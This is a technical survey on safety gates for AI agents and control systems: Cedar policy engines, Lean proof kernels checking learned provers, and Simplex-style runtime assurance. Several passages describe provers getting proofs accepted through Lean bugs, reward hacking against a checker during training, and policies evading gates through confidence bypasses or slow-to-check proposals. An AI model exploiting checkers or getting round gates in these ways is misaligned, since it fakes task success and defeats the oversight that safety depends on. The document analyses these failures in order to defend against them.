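Other agent systems also use Cedar. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a tool that checks every system operation in an agent's script against Cedar rules. Nvidia is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its system for confining agents, partly because a program can always determine how two sets of Cedar rules compare (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, December 2026) describes another AWS service, which uses automated reasoning to block agents' tool calls.

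Cedar evaluates each request alone, so it can't enforce a limit on a running total or require an earlier approval. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension that adds rules about past events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Cedar's analysis tools, which automatically search for logical errors, don't work on these rules.

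### Two payments from one balance

A record of the past helps only if it is current. Suppose an account holds 100 and the rules forbid payments larger than the balance. Two agents each propose to pay 80 at about the same time:

| Step | First payment | Second payment | True balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engine reads a balance of 100 | Engine reads a balance of 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 is less than 100, so it allows the payment | 80 is less than 100, so it allows the payment | 100 |
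| 3 | Bank deducts 80 | | 20 |
| 4 | | Bank deducts 80 | −60 |

Each decision was correct for the balance the engine had read, so proving that the engine applies the rule correctly would not prevent the overdraft. Tether's theorems assume that actions happen one after another and that the engine updates its state after each one. If several agents share files or accounts, something has to put their actions in sequence.

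One solution is to check the balance and make the payment in a single step that no other payment can interrupt, called an *atomic* operation. The bank's database compares 80 with 100 and reduces the balance to 20 before checking the second payment. It then compares 80 with 20 and rejects the second payment.

Another fix is to give the balance a version number. Both checks read a balance of 100 at version 7. For the first payment, the database confirms that the version is still 7, deducts 80, and changes the version to 8. The second payment's update also requires version 7, so the database rejects the update. The engine then reads the balance again, finds 20, and denies the payment.

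A payment rejected for an outdated version doesn't necessarily break a rule. If both agents had wanted to pay 40, the second payment would have failed at first, passed a new check against the remaining 60, and left 20. Version numbers work well when collisions are rare, because no payment has to wait for another. If many agents use the same account, most attempts may have to start again. The database must also compare the version and change the balance in one atomic step. Otherwise, another payment could change the balance between the comparison and the update.

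Both solutions have to act on the bank's actual balance. If the engine locks only its own copy, a payment from another system can still change the bank's balance between the check and the deduction.

The same problem affects spending limits. InfoQ describes an example from AWS in which three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a limit of $5,000. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each check, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, which in effect reserves the money before each transfer finishes, the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the engine denies it.

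Rules can become outdated too. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that when an administrator adds or changes a rule about past events, the engine ends all active sessions that use such rules. The next request in an ended session fails with a conflict error, and the agent has to start a new session. This avoids judging an old history by new rules, but the new session has no record of what the agent did before.

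### When the record differs from what happened

An engine's record is an estimate of the state, not direct evidence of what happened to the money. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the AgentCore engine records a "request" when it allows a call, a "response" when the tool reports success, and an "error" when the engine denies the call or the tool reports a failure.

If a tool pays $80 and the connection fails before it can report back, the record contains no response even though the money has gone. If the agent tries again and the rules count only responses, the customer may pay twice. Counting requests avoids this, but it also counts payments that never happened, so two failed transfers of $2,000 each would leave only $1,000 of a $5,000 limit. A better remedy is to give each payment a unique number and have the bank execute only one payment per number, so that a repeated request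 doesn't make a second payment.

The record can also lag, because AgentCore adds a response shortly after the call finishes. AWS advises agents to wait for that entry before making a call that depends on it. Until the entry appears, a rule that requires an earlier approval may deny a payment that has one, and a rule that forbids a second payment may allow it because the first isn't recorded yet. AWS's history rules also cover only one session, so a firm spending limit belongs in the bank's own system.

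Tether narrows this gap by observing what a command does instead of relying on a tool's report. This works best for files on its own machine. Tether can record that a request went to an outside server, but not what the server did with it. If the engine denies a later step of the same command, Tether can discard the file changes but can't take back a request it has already forwarded.

### What the agent does after a denial

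After a denial, an agent can retry, replan or stop. Cedar gives the same answer whenever the request, rules and data are the same, so retrying makes sense only if one of them has changed, such as through a new approval or a fresh reading of the balance. To replan, the agent looks for another permitted way to do the task. For example, if the rules don't permit a $600 refund, it can refer the case to a manager.

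A clear denial helps the agent choose its next action, and Tether's rules can include a short reason. The agent also has to account for the denial in later steps. For example, if the engine blocks it from creating a file it planned to edit, the agent must not continue as though the file existed.

Stopping usually means handing the task to another program or a person. In Suh and colleagues' system, a blocked task can go to a more flexible agent, back to the learning program, or to a person. Sistla and colleagues suggest that Tether could ask the user about some actions instead of denying them. This would let some harmless work continue, but frequent questions can lead people to approve requests without reading them.

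Tether blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. This is the closest its experiments come to measuring how many tasks fail because of denials, since the agents were recorded and could not respond to one. If all of those runs would otherwise have succeeded and none could recover, the success rate would fall by 4.7 percentage points. The drop would be smaller if agents found another permitted route. Blocking all database access would probably make it larger, since many programming tasks need a database. Tether's tracing also slowed the experiments significantly, but Sistla and colleagues give no figure.

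To measure the loss properly, researchers would have to run the same live agents on the same tasks with and without the engine. Companies can start with AgentCore's log-only mode, which blocks nothing but records what the engine would have denied. The log shows how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work, but not whether the agent would have found another way to finish it.

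## Learned theorem provers and the proof kernel

A language model helped write Tether's proofs about access rules, and Lean checked every step. AI companies now use the same arrangement to produce new mathematics. A learned model searches for a proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks whether the finished proof is valid.

The policy is a model that reads the *open goals*, the statements still to be proved, and proposes *tactics*, short instructions such as "simplify this equation". The Lean software outside the kernel runs each tactic, updates the goals and turns the successful steps into a fully detailed proof. The kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows Lean's basic rules and the proof establishes the stated theorem.

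The model must not be able to change the theorem it is proving. In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), the surrounding software keeps the text before and after the proof fixed, and the model writes only the proof. After a failure, the model receives its previous attempt, Lean's error messages and relevant search results. Its instructions include a warning that a mathematical fact may still exist when Lean doesn't recognise the theorem's name.

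### A rejected step and an accepted one

*RePro* (2026) gives an example from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The theorem is that for every real number *x*,

(*x* + 5)(*x* − 4) − *x*(*x* − 1) = 2*x* − 20.

1. The state contains one open goal, which is this equation.
2. The model proposes `norm_num`, a tactic meant mainly for arithmetic with specific numbers. It doesn't prove the equation, so Lean reports an error. The kernel never receives a finished proof.
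3. A suitable proposal is `ring`, which multiplies out both sides and collects the terms. The left side becomes *x*² + *x* − 20 − *x*² + *x*, which equals 2*x* − 20.
4. The surrounding software builds a detailed proof from the laws of algebra. The kernel accepts it, and no goals remain.

The equation was true all along, so the rejection in step 2 showed only that the model had chosen the wrong tactic.

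### Why a rejection costs so little

The open goals of a proof are data in the computer's memory, so the model and Lean can read exactly the same data, whereas a car's software has to estimate its position from sensors. The search doesn't affect the outside world, so Lean can discard a failed attempt and start again from the same goals. The system also needs no fallback, because it can return no proof if it never finds one.

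This makes it practical to reject thousands of attempts. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) reports results on miniF2F, a set of competition problems. Its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, solved 61.9% of the test problems with one attempt each, 82.4% with 32 attempts and 88.9% with 8,192.

The same model solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark drawn from a university mathematics competition. Sixteen months later, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) had solved all 672 problems in the current version, at an average cost of about $74 each and a maximum of $1,469. Lean checked both systems' proofs, so trusting the proofs from the much better policy required no new argument.

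### Proposal quality and proof validity in geometry

*Dense Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in a Unified Geometry State* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the separation claim for a geometry solver. A language model suggests theorems to apply, points to add and equations to try. An exact engine with fewer than 200 rules makes the deductions and records which facts each new fact depends on.

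Suppose the model suggests that two segments are equal because they look equal in the diagram. The engine can use this, but it marks the suggestion as open until it can derive it from the facts given in the problem. If Γ₀ stands for the given facts, *U* for the open suggestions that a derivation uses, and *g* for the goal, the theorem guarantees that

(Γ₀ and *U*) implies *g*.

When *U* is empty, the goal follows from the given facts alone. This holds however the proposals are generated, even by random guessing. The quality of the proposals affects which proofs the solver finds in the time available, but not whether an accepted proof is valid.

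The result holds only if each of the engine's rules is sound, which Xu and colleagues assume, and the record of dependencies is complete. Even then, the proof is valid only for the formal version of the problem, which a language model produces from the text and diagram.

That last condition complicates their main experiment. The solver averaged 90.8% on three benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 86.8% with a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The engine stayed the same, but each model translated the problems as well as proposing steps, so some of the difference may come from translation. Translation clearly affects the score, since the average fell to 81.3% when Claude translated each problem in a single pass instead of in stages.

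### A theorem that few people have understood

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives, so no efficient method can do this unless P = NP.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote the next day that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, could not read the paper without AI help. The proof has a Lean certificate, as do some of the other results, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem while still working out why it is true.

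Readers still need to read the formal statement. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release in which a reader could check 12 formal statements instead of 249 pages. A reader must also check any new definitions that the statements use.

### Formal statements that don't match the intended problem

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement captures what a mathematician meant. Some mismatches come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers can't go below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. As a result, (*a* − *b*) + *b* = *a* fails for natural numbers in Lean when *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, since the left side equals 3.

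Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, checked about 10,000 formal problems from five benchmarks and their variants. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and proved that something was wrong in 398 of these cases, for example by finding a counterexample. Many problems appear in several variants, so these figures don't give an error rate.

In one CombiBench problem, the formal statement assumed that no number smaller than *N* was a period of a sequence. Zero always counts as a period, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions were therefore contradictory. Anything can be proved from a contradiction, so a prover could "solve" the problem without doing the intended mathematics.

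A weaker statement can also make a hard problem easy. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the one Erdős intended, but nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The kernel correctly accepted the proof because it was valid for the formal statement.

Errors in formal statements can also lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 problems whose formal statements could not be proved. Two provers solved none of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two.

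Language models can help find such mismatches, but people still have to review the results. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known errors, while about three-quarters of its warnings were false.

### When Lean reports success without a complete proof

DeepSeek trained its provers with a reward of 1 if Lean verified a proof and 0 otherwise. Its 2025 paper reports that the 7-billion-parameter model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the 671-billion-parameter model did not. DeepSeek presented this as a skill that the smaller model had discovered in training. The smaller model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function for working with the sizes of sets, which the larger model did not use at all in its proofs.

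Lean users found another explanation for some of the smaller model's proofs. These proofs contained `apply?`, a tactic that searches for useful theorems while a person is writing a proof. It leaves a placeholder, and Lean normally warns that the proof is incomplete. Before Lean 4.20, however, a fault in the software around the kernel could suppress the warning, and Lean would report success for a theorem that had never passed the ordinary kernel check.

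The fault occurred when the placeholder encountered a mismatch between *universe levels*, the layers into which Lean sorts types to avoid logical paradoxes. Rute (2025) explained on Lean's discussion forum that `Cardinal.toNat` raises the level in a proof, which can trigger the fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list at least three affected proofs, one in miniF2F and two in PutnamBench. Rute expected the miniF2F score to change by only one solution.

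Outside scrutiny helped here. In a forum thread from the day of the announcement (Jiang, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2*), Tsoukalas had already asked DeepSeek for its PutnamBench proofs to validate them before adding the model to the leaderboard.

Searching a proof's text for placeholders can miss gaps. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines another proof by the 7-billion-parameter model. The proof looks like an ordinary induction, and for the inductive step it tries several tactics before falling back on `apply?`. The file compiles and doesn't contain `sorry`, Lean's usual word for a missing proof. But when the researchers listed the axioms the theorem depends on, they found `sorryAx`, which Lean uses to fill such gaps.

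Listing a theorem's axioms is therefore a better test. It also exposes proofs that use `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the result. Such a proof depends on the whole compiler being correct, and compiler bugs have led Lean to accept contradictions.

Faults outside the kernel continue to appear. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a short, meaningless file that Lean 4.33.1 marks as a correct proof of the theorem. The file exploits a bug in the substring function. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review Lean's code.

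### Bugs in the kernel

A *soundness bug* lets the kernel accept a false theorem. This is the most serious kind of fault because anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove anything. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants.

Lean's developers fixed two such bugs in one week of July 2026. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the earlier one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that bug requires a malicious *metaprogram*, a program that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file. The metaprogram shares memory with the kernel and has cruder ways of making Lean accept a bad proof, so this setup already violates the no-bypass condition.

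A tool called Comparator avoids this problem. It runs the untrusted file in a sandbox and exports the resulting proof as plain data, which can't run code. It then compares the theorem with a trusted copy, allows only approved axioms and has a kernel check the exported proof. Hulin's bug didn't affect users of Comparator.

The other bug did. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian reproduces an account of the fault by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator.

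Lean users can define new types of data, including types nested inside others. To check a nested type, the kernel generates an extra type. This extra type omitted any parameter that the original type's contents never used, so the kernel never checked that parameter. Kumar's file hid an invalid expression in such a parameter. Lean's surrounding software would have caught the error, but a metaprogram sent the definition directly to the kernel.

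Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

### Rechecking with another kernel

Anyone can recheck an exported proof with an independently written kernel. If it disagrees with the original kernel, at least one of them has a bug. Lean (2026) lists several kernels, including two written in Rust, and runs a public site where people can submit their own.

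Kumar's disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel. Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel missed, but because of an unrelated bug, it didn't verify the name of a type in another kind of expression. Kumar's file put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the spot that Lean's kernel didn't check. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before anyone reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

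Another kernel, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its developers had copied the design of that part. Rewriting a kernel in a different language gives little protection against faults in the logic that the new version copies.

Users also can't multiply the two kernels' error rates, as engineers can for independent braking systems, because someone who knows a bug in each kernel can build a proof that uses both. A second kernel still makes an attack much harder, because the attacker needs two bugs that are unfixed at the same time and work together in one proof. Lean (2026) therefore advises people who check possibly malicious proofs to update both kernels.

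### Training a prover against its checker

When every accepted proof gets a reward of 1, an exploit is rewarded as much as a real proof. In each round of training, DeepSeek generated 32 candidate proofs for each of 256 theorems, or 8,192 in total. If the model found an exploit once in 100,000 attempts, it would find one about every 12 rounds. If the other 31 candidates for that theorem fail, only the exploit gets a reward, and training makes the model more likely to use it again.

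*LeanTree* (2025) suggests this may explain why DeepSeek's smaller model did better than the larger one on some problems about the sizes of sets. Xu and colleagues' result covers any source of proposals, but it assumes the checker is sound. If the checker has a rare fault that random guessing might never find, a model trained on the checker's verdicts may still come to rely on it, so the risk depends on the model as well as the checker.

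Experts disagree about how serious this will become. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, two practitioners, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether an AI-generated proof with a hidden flaw will pass Comparator within a year and withstand at least 48 hours of expert attention. The flaw could be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

Max expects this to happen because reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and companies have strong incentives to train on Lean. He also points out that it's unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them, or its models exploited some in training.

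Thomas also expects models to cheat, but he thinks experts will catch them quickly. Attacks on Lean usually need distinctive code, and experts can examine an exported proof in many ways without running the attacker's program. For example, Lean immediately rejects the invalid definition in the Collatz disproof if they write it out as ordinary Lean code.

The Collatz case supports Thomas only in part. Reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat, but a disproof of a famous conjecture was bound to attract suspicion. Thomas worries about a small exploit buried in a very large proof, since language models can produce 100 million lines of code.

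Developers can make exploits less rewarding. LeanTree bans `apply?` by default, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend calculating rewards with the strictest available checks, including a list of each theorem's axioms. Developers could keep one independent kernel out of training and use it only to check finished proofs. The model would then earn no reward for exploiting faults unique to that kernel, but it could still learn to exploit faults the kernel shares with the one used in training.

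## When the safety claim can rest on the executor alone

A proof kernel reads the exact proof and can reject every proof without causing harm, but even its guarantee can fail. A safety guarantee for a car or a power grid depends on more conditions.

The separation claim is the conclusion of an argument with six premises:

1. The policy can affect the world only through the gate.
2. The gate admits only actions that keep the system safe and recoverable.
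3. The state estimate is good enough for the gate and the fallback to decide correctly.
4. The gate and the fallback always run on time.
5. The fallback keeps the system safe from every recoverable state.
6. The specification rules out the harm that matters.

Therefore, the system never causes that harm, whatever the policy proposes.

The argument is valid because every action comes either from the policy through the gate or from the fallback, and the premises imply that both are safe. None of the premises requires the policy to be good, but each is a claim about a real machine and could be false.

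### No bypass

Suppose a fault lets the policy send commands straight to the motors 1% of the time, and half of those commands are bad. The system then carries out bad commands at least 0.5% of the time, however good the gate is.

A bypass can also be a rule in the software. Wan and colleagues give the example of a gate that skips its check when the policy reports high confidence. Such a gate would never check a policy that always reported high confidence. By contrast, the policy can safely suggest which of the already certified actions to consider, because its suggestions can only shrink the permitted set.

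### A gate that is wrong 5% of the time

In September 2026, Wan and colleagues worked out what happens when a gate occasionally errs and the policy can try again. They count an action as bad if the design-time analysis does not show that taking it in the true state keeps the system safe and recoverable.

In their example, the policy offers one candidate action after another, and the system carries out the first one the gate admits. Every candidate is bad, and the gate wrongly admits each with probability 0.05. If the errors are independent, the gate rejects all *n* candidates with probability 0.95ⁿ, so it admits a bad one with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. The result depends on how the errors are related:

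| Candidates | Independent errors | Errors that never coincide | Errors that always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.05 |

This can happen without a hostile policy, because retrying is a normal way to use a language model. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) describes the same problem in programming, where some wrong programs pass their tests and more attempts don't help tell them from correct ones. A sound proof checker is the exception because it accepts only valid proofs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the best number of attempts is often small.

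The fix is to certify the whole set of permitted actions at once. The gate computes this set without relying on the policy, and a set with even one bad action counts as a failure. If the probability of failure at a given decision is 0.05, the chance of executing a bad proposal there is at most 0.05, even if the policy searches through a million candidates.

This condition, which Wan and colleagues call *setwise soundness*, is sufficient because the system carries out only proposals from the set, so it can't carry out a bad action if the set contains none. The condition is also necessary for a bound that holds for every policy. A policy with access to the true state and the permitted set could pick a bad action whenever the set contained one, so the worst-case risk equals the set's failure rate. Few real policies have that information, but a bound for every policy has to cover those that do.

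With 50 candidates, engineers could keep the set's failure rate below 5% by testing each candidate at an error rate of 0.1%. This doesn't work for steering angles, because there are infinitely many of them. Instead, the gate can estimate a region that contains the true state and permit only actions that are safe everywhere in that region.

The region has to contain the true values of all the state variables at once. If a robot has 13 of them, each with an independent 95% interval, all 13 intervals are correct only 51% of the time.

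Setwise soundness limits the risk from bad proposals, meaning actions that lack a certificate. Safety also requires a working fallback and no way to bypass the executor. Setwise soundness is not strictly necessary for safety, because an uncertified action may turn out to be harmless.

### The risk over a whole run

For a run of *T* decisions, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of violating the specification is at most

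Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state is outside the estimated region at any point during the run. Each ε is the chance that, at one decision, the gate's calculation permits an action that is unsafe for some state in the region. η is the chance that the design-time safety case fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work where engineers had shown it would.

If each ε is 0.001, the errors sum to 1 over 1,000 decisions, and the bound is useless. If the gate instead calculates exactly, without random sampling, every ε is zero and the bound becomes Γ + η. With Γ at 1% and η at 0.1%, the risk for the whole run is at most 1.1%. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only for the state estimate and making the gate deterministic. In classical Simplex, the state is also known exactly, so only η remains.

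The bound still holds if someone replaces the policy mid-run, even with a hostile one, provided Γ is valid for every policy. Calibrating the estimate on data from one policy can't establish that, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' example showed.

The theorem also assumes a single gate. A car with separate gates for steering and braking would need a new analysis.

### When two states look alike

Suppose a robot faces a glass door, and its sensors can barely tell whether the door is open. Driving forward is right if the door is open and wrong if it is closed. Wan and colleagues prove that every gate in this position satisfies

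α + β + δ ≥ 1.

- α is the gate's risk when the door is closed: the chance that its permitted set contains a bad action.
- β is the chance that the gate fails to permit "forward" when the door is open.
- δ measures how well the readings distinguish the two states, from 0 if they never do to 1 if they always do. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any set of readings.

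Suppose δ is 0.1 and, for the robot to be useful, the gate must permit "forward" at least 95% of the time when the door is open (β = 0.05). Closing the door can lower that probability by at most 0.1, so the gate still permits "forward" at least 85% of the time, and the risk α is at least 0.85. If engineers instead require a risk of at most 1%, the gate can permit "forward" at most 11% of the time when the door is open.

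Better software can't overcome this limit, because it applies to every way of using the same readings. Taking more readings can help only if the door affects them, and even then slowly. For sensors with a linear response and normally distributed noise, δ after *T* readings is at most √*T*/2 times the difference the door makes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If that difference is 0.02, 100 readings give a δ of at most 0.1. Reducing both α and β to 0.05 requires a δ of at least 0.9, and so at least 8,100 readings.

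The theorem leaves the robot options other than crashing or standing still. Engineers could rule out the dangerous state in advance by removing the door. The gate could also permit only actions that are safe in both states, such as taking another corridor. If no such action exists, the gate hands control to the fallback.

### When an attacker controls some of the measurements

An attacker, unlike random noise, can choose false readings to mislead the gate. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, studies this problem in mobile networks, where a learned policy may shift traffic between cells. The gate relies partly on measurements from handsets, which an attacker may own.

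When two measurements disagree, a third is needed to tell which is false, as with braking channels. In general, if an attacker can corrupt any *q* measurements, the gate must still be able to determine the safety-relevant facts after any 2*q* are removed. Three thermometers, one of which may be false, meet this condition because removing any two leaves one to give the temperature.

Al-Eryani proves that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a gate that intervenes only after the state crosses a set threshold. The theorem assumes that measurements are noise-free and that the policy can push the network into the states the attacker hides.

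The gate needs only enough of the state to apply the safety rule. In a simulated network of six cells, the gate could tolerate one corrupted measurement when the rule covered every cell, two when it covered a single cell, and three when it covered only total traffic. Three trusted counters that the attacker could not influence helped even more, because the gate could then tolerate false values in all six handset measurements at once.

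Al-Eryani also tested gates that had too few reliable measurements, so that a safe state and an unsafe one produced identical readings. The safety limit was 1:

| Gate | Highest value reached | Switch to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts one possible state, chosen by the attacker | 52.9 | Never |
| Treats any ambiguity as danger | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| Switches if any possible state is near the limit | 0.580 | Step 13 |

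The third gate kept the network safe and interfered later than the second. However, an attacker who can push the state to the threshold can still trigger the fallback at will, causing a loss of service rather than a safety failure.

### Timing and shared faults

A correct gate doesn't help if it runs too late. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) assumes in its safety proof that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous. Any real delay adds to the distance the gate must allow for. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates alarms for robots, similarly argues that an alarm helps only while an effective intervention is still available.

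Designers also have to decide what happens if a check takes too long. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) then blocks high-risk actions but may let lower-risk ones through if the system logs them. The safety of the actions it lets through depends on the policy again. A policy could avoid the gate by learning to submit proposals that are slow to check.

A single fault can also disable the gate and the fallback together. In early Simplex designs, both ran on the same processor and operating system as the policy. Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, point out that these designs protect only against faults in the policy's software. If the operating system crashes and stops the gate or the fallback, the machine is no longer protected, even though the proofs about both programs are still correct.

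One remedy is separate hardware. *S3A* (2012) describes a later design, System-Level Simplex, that moved the gate and the fallback to their own chip. Separate cores on one ordinary processor provide weaker isolation. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a fault in the most privileged core can disrupt the power and clock settings of the whole platform, so full isolation requires two boards.

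A cheaper option is a *hypervisor*, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) gives one virtual machine control of the sensors, motors, gate and fallback, and runs the neural network in another. But *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention* (2025) explains that such hypervisors can't fully guarantee timing, because the virtual machines still share a cache, main memory and a data bus. Heavy memory use by the network could therefore delay the gate without altering any of its data.

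Jagtap and colleagues instead let the whole computer crash and restart. A hardware timer restarts it if the safety software fails to report on time in any cycle, and the computer reloads clean copies of its programs from read-only memory. Until it is running again, the motors and brakes keep following the last command.

The gate must therefore check that the machine would stay safe and recoverable even if the computer restarted immediately after the policy's next action. For the car approaching an obstacle at 20 m/s, a half-second restart could extend the policy's acceleration from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds. The required gap then grows from 36.4 to 52.1 metres, by the Simplex gate formula.

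Jagtap and colleagues tested the method by injecting faults into the control software of a pendulum and a laboratory helicopter. Their guarantee assumes that a fault can stop the gate and the fallback from producing output but can't make their output wrong. It also assumes that the hardware is reliable and that the computer runs long enough after each restart for the fallback to act.

None of these measures helps if the gate and the policy use the same faulty sensor. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that a filter can repeat the planner's mistake if it shares the planner's corrupted camera images or map. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the same fault can undermine the fallback. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) stresses that dividing a system into modules doesn't make them independent. Engineers still have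 to look for common causes of failure in sensors, data preparation, hardware, training data and development tools.

Sharing a sensor between the policy and the gate also removes a layer of protection that isn't part of the separation claim. A good policy with its own sensor will usually still avoid the obstacle when only the gate's sensor fails, but if they share that sensor, both may miss the obstacle.

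### A fallback that always works

Al-Eryani requires the fallback in the mobile network to have more control over the traffic than the policy, since otherwise it couldn't undo what the policy had done. A fallback also depends on its surroundings. In an example from *Physical AI*, a robot that must not carry a mug into a restricted area can put it down only if a suitable surface is within reach.

Stopping and waiting can also fail as a fallback. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that some had to wait, which added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage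 shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks.

Waiting for help is reasonable for one car, but the same event made many cars need help at once. A test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

Waiting also uses energy. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of power and blocked the road for hours. Such a car is recoverable only while it has enough charge to move out of the way, so a gate would have to include the battery level in the state, as the gate on Phan and colleagues' rover did.

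### Harm outside the specification

A stationary car can satisfy every collision rule while blocking a fire engine. During the San Francisco power cut, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, according to Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law. Clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each car's software and remote operators treat it as independent of the others.

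A proof about each car separately would not cover this harm, even with accurate sensors. Engineers could add a rule against blocking emergency routes, but a gate would then have to predict how traffic would build up around the car, which is much harder to model than braking distance. Extending the specification can therefore make the other premises harder to satisfy.

### Should the executor use learned information?

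Strict separation keeps all learned components out of the executor. *GURU* argues that a learned model's confidence is useful evidence but can't replace an independent check, because the model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. It finds the same principle in guidance on nuclear power, aviation and space. These documents range from a proposed regulation to research papers and don't form a single certification standard.

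The case for cooperation is that an executor without learned information may be too cautious to be useful. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which has a simple lidar detector guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the equipment. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* 0.2 metres, it would detect every obstacle at least 0.7 metres tall at a distance of 50 metres. From this guarantee, engineers can calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time.

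When the learned system misses an obstacle, Perception Simplex brakes the car to a halt. But its detector doesn't recognise lanes, so the car may also stop for something harmless in the next lane.

Synergistic Simplex adds two links. The first runs from the executor to the policy. If a proposed path is unsafe, the executor reports the constraint and requests a new path. If the new path fails the same check, the executor brakes. Retrying can't weaken the safety guarantee if the check is sound.

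The second link runs the other way and is more controversial, because the executor uses the learned system's lane detection. The executor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues report that current safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit an executor from relying on learned output that nobody can verify.

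Bansal and colleagues propose that the executor may use a learned function only if that function neither feeds into the learned function it guards nor depends on it. When the executor guards obstacle detection, it can use lane detection, which doesn't affect obstacle detection. It can't use an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the executor. The rule also excludes functions that use the detector's results, because these would create a loop that the paper's analysis can't handle.

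They tested the lane link in a driving simulator, with the learned system made to miss a parked obstacle. Each design had 10 runs in each situation:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

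When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither safety design completed a route, because each run ended once the car stopped. Bansal and colleagues tested the other link in a different simulator, whose planner could respond to constraints. The planner completed 29 of 39 routes (74%), but only when it started to change lanes early enough. They have not yet tested both links in one system.

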